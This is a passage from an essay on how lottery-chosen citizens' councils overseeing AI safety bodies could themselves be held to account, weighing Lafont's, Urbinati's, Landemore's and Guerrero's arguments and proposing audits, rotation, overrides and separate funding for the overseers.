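In the same speech, Chwalisz replies to the critics that these experiments are building blocks for something better. There is some evidence for this. The format of Meta's first forum has since spread to other companies, and organisers have learned how to brief people on AI in several languages. Someone who sets up a citizens' council in 2027 will be able to hire moderators who have done this before.

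Both views can be right about the same event. The charge is most convincing when a company keeps the decision, the data and the trained people to itself, while the reply is more convincing when a public body could reuse what the company paid for. Organisers who work with a company could therefore insist on owning the briefing materials and the results. They could also insist that the company commit in writing, before the first meeting, to which decisions the results could change. A refusal to name any would suggest that the company does not intend the exercise to influence its decisions.

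An AI safety body could gain unearned legitimacy in the same way. A government institute could hold an annual assembly on harmless subjects and present itself as democratic, even though its council had no right to see any test results.

### Lafont's objection to deference

Even if a council is free of capture, well informed and honest, its members have power over people who did not choose them. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that the rest of the public has no good reason to defer to such a group.

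Council members change their minds as they deliberate, so their conclusion no longer reflects what the public thinks. Supporters answer that it is what the public would think if everyone had deliberated. Lafont replies that people who disagree with the conclusion cannot tell whether the members who share their values were in the majority or the minority. They would have to obey without knowing whether anyone had reached the decision for reasons they could accept.

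In an invented example, 60 of a council's 100 members arrive opposed to letting companies release models that carry a certain small risk, and only 30 are still opposed by the end. A member of the public who also opposes such releases learns that half of the members who shared that view gave it up. This is a good reason for them to look at the arguments, but not enough reason to drop their own opposition, because nobody can tell them which half they would have joined.

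Lafont still sees a role for citizens' assemblies in starting wider debates rather than ending them. They can challenge a decision the majority supports, warn citizens that politicians are ignoring them, or draw attention to a subject before most people have thought about it. An oversight council that investigates a safety body and publishes what it finds would fit this role well.

The political theorist Nadia Urbinati, who wrote *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024) with Lafont, is more concerned about the citizens who are not selected. In an election, candidates say what they stand for, parties make conflicting interests visible, and losers can organise to win next time. Members drawn by lottery make no promises and speak for no party, and citizens who dislike the result have no rival to vote for. Instead of an equal vote, citizens have an equal but very small chance of being picked. An adult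 would wait on average about a million years for a seat on a British council of 100 with two-year terms.

Hélène Landemore answers in *Open Democracy* (2020) that people already defer to others most of the time. Few voters follow their parliament's work in detail, and hardly anyone reads court judgments. Deference to a council need not be blind if its meetings are open, anyone can submit evidence, and citizens can demand a referendum on the result. The public could also vote to adopt selection by lottery.

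This reply defends some councils better than others. Voters can remove a parliament even if they did not follow it closely, but they cannot vote out a council member chosen by lottery. Open meetings are also difficult when much of the evidence is secret. But an oversight council watches experts to whom the public already defers, often without knowing they exist, and does not replace a parliament. If the council can only question these experts and publish its findings, people have to take less on trust than before. Lafont's objection applies fully when the council makes the final decision, for example when it sets a binding limit on risk.

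In *Lottocracy* (2024), Alexander Guerrero argues that elections hold politicians to account only if voters know what the politicians are doing and can judge it. On complicated subjects voters mostly can't, whereas industries can afford to follow legislation closely, so politicians answer to the industries instead. Guerrero would replace elected legislatures with lottery-chosen ones that each handle a single subject. He argues that the benefit of having members whom nobody helped into office far outweighs the loss of elections that voters can't use properly.

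AI safety seems to be the kind of subject Guerrero has in mind, since few voters could tell whether an evaluator redacted too much. But opposition parties and journalists look for failures on voters' behalf, and a disaster is easy to notice. A government that had ignored warnings about a model would probably lose votes at the next election. Guerrero's claim that members chosen by lottery are harder to capture is also largely untested, because no such legislature exists and so no industry has yet had a strong reason to corrupt one.

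### Six ways to hold the council to account

The easiest remedy is for the council to publish its reasons. It could release its vote counts, its minority opinions and an anonymous record of how many members changed their minds and why. Outsiders could then challenge the council's reasoning, which is most of what Lafont asks for. Members could still hide their bad reasons for a decision by giving good ones.

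Rotation limits how long a captured member can do harm, but it also lets members escape the consequences of their decisions. Athens dealt with this by examining officials when they left office. Officials chosen by lot had to account for their conduct and for any public money they had handled, any citizen could bring a complaint, and the auditors were also chosen by lot. A modern council could end each term with a public hearing at which departing members answer questions about their record.

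Allowing the public to recall members by petition, removing them before their terms end, is dangerous because an AI company could pay for campaigns against anyone who had voted to criticise it. A safer rule, like the Oversight Board's, is never to remove members for how they voted. Members should lose their seats for taking money or leaking secrets, with a court or a large majority of their colleagues deciding.

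A second lottery panel could audit the council by hearing the same evidence and reaching its own conclusion. If the population, once informed, would split 60 to 40, a council of 100 and a fresh panel of 50 will reach the same verdict about 88 percent of the time. If it would split 52 to 48, they will agree only about half the time, even if both are honest. A single disagreement is therefore more likely to reflect a close question than misconduct. If the council repeatedly sided with the safety body when fresh panels did not, that would justify an investigation. Each audit might cost about half a million pounds, as Climate Assembly UK did, so the auditors could review only a few decisions, chosen at random.

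A referendum answers Lafont most directly, because everyone gets a say, but it is slow and expensive. The UK's 2011 referendum on its voting system cost about £75 million, enough for more than 140 assemblies of that size. Money can also influence the result. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent around $200 million on a successful California ballot measure that exempted them from treating drivers as employees. A referendum makes most sense for deciding whether to create a council, or to renew it after ten years, and least sense for deciding whether one test report was honest.

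Legislative override would let parliament reverse a finding or a limit by a vote within, say, 60 days. This partly answers Urbinati's objection, since parties would have to take sides and voters could punish them. But a government with a majority could override every finding it disliked, just as ministers with a majority can abolish NHS governors. Requiring a debate, a recorded vote and written reasons would make each override visible, but would not prevent this.

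Published reasons, a single term and a hearing at the end of that term seem enough to start with for a citizens' council with limited powers. If the council gains the power to bind a safety body, it should also be subject to occasional audits and to override by the legislature. A global human council would have to rely more on fresh panels, because it has no parliament above it and a worldwide referendum is not feasible.

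### Who watches the last overseer

A council and its auditors can be arranged in a loop, in which each one can check another and none has the last word on everything. Otherwise, if the council needs an auditor, that auditor would seem to need one too, and so on without end.

In Britain, the citizens' council would judge the AI Security Institute. Parliament could override the council, and voters could remove the MPs who did so. The institute could publish a rebuttal of any finding, and could go to court if it thought the council had exceeded its powers. A new panel chosen by lottery would audit a sample of the council's decisions and report to the public. The panel would need no permanent overseer because it would dissolve after one report, and the next panel could be asked to review the same case.

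A loop of overseers protects the public only if its parts can fail separately. Suppose the council, the audit panel and the parliamentary committee each have a 10 percent chance of being captured in a given period. If those chances are independent, all three will be captured in about one period in a thousand. If there is also a 5 percent chance that something captures all three at once, such as a single donor or a governing party that controls every budget, the risk of total failure rises to about 5 percent. Removing that common cause would then reduce the risk far more than adding a fourth overseer.

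The three should therefore get their money, members and technical advice from different places. This is hard in AI because the same small group of experts moves between companies, evaluators and governments. Paul Christiano, for example, was one of Anthropic's first trustees and worked at the American safety body before joining the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. Even if no one acts improperly, three overseers who take advice from the same few people could all make the same mistake.

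Mutual checks can also end in deadlock, with each body waiting for another. The rules should specify in advance what happens in the meantime. If the council and the institute disagree about whether a warning is justified, they could publish both versions on the same day. If they disagree about clearing a dangerous model, the model could stay unreleased until Parliament votes or a fixed period runs out. The length of that period would determine who gains from delay, so the institute, the council and the companies should not set it.
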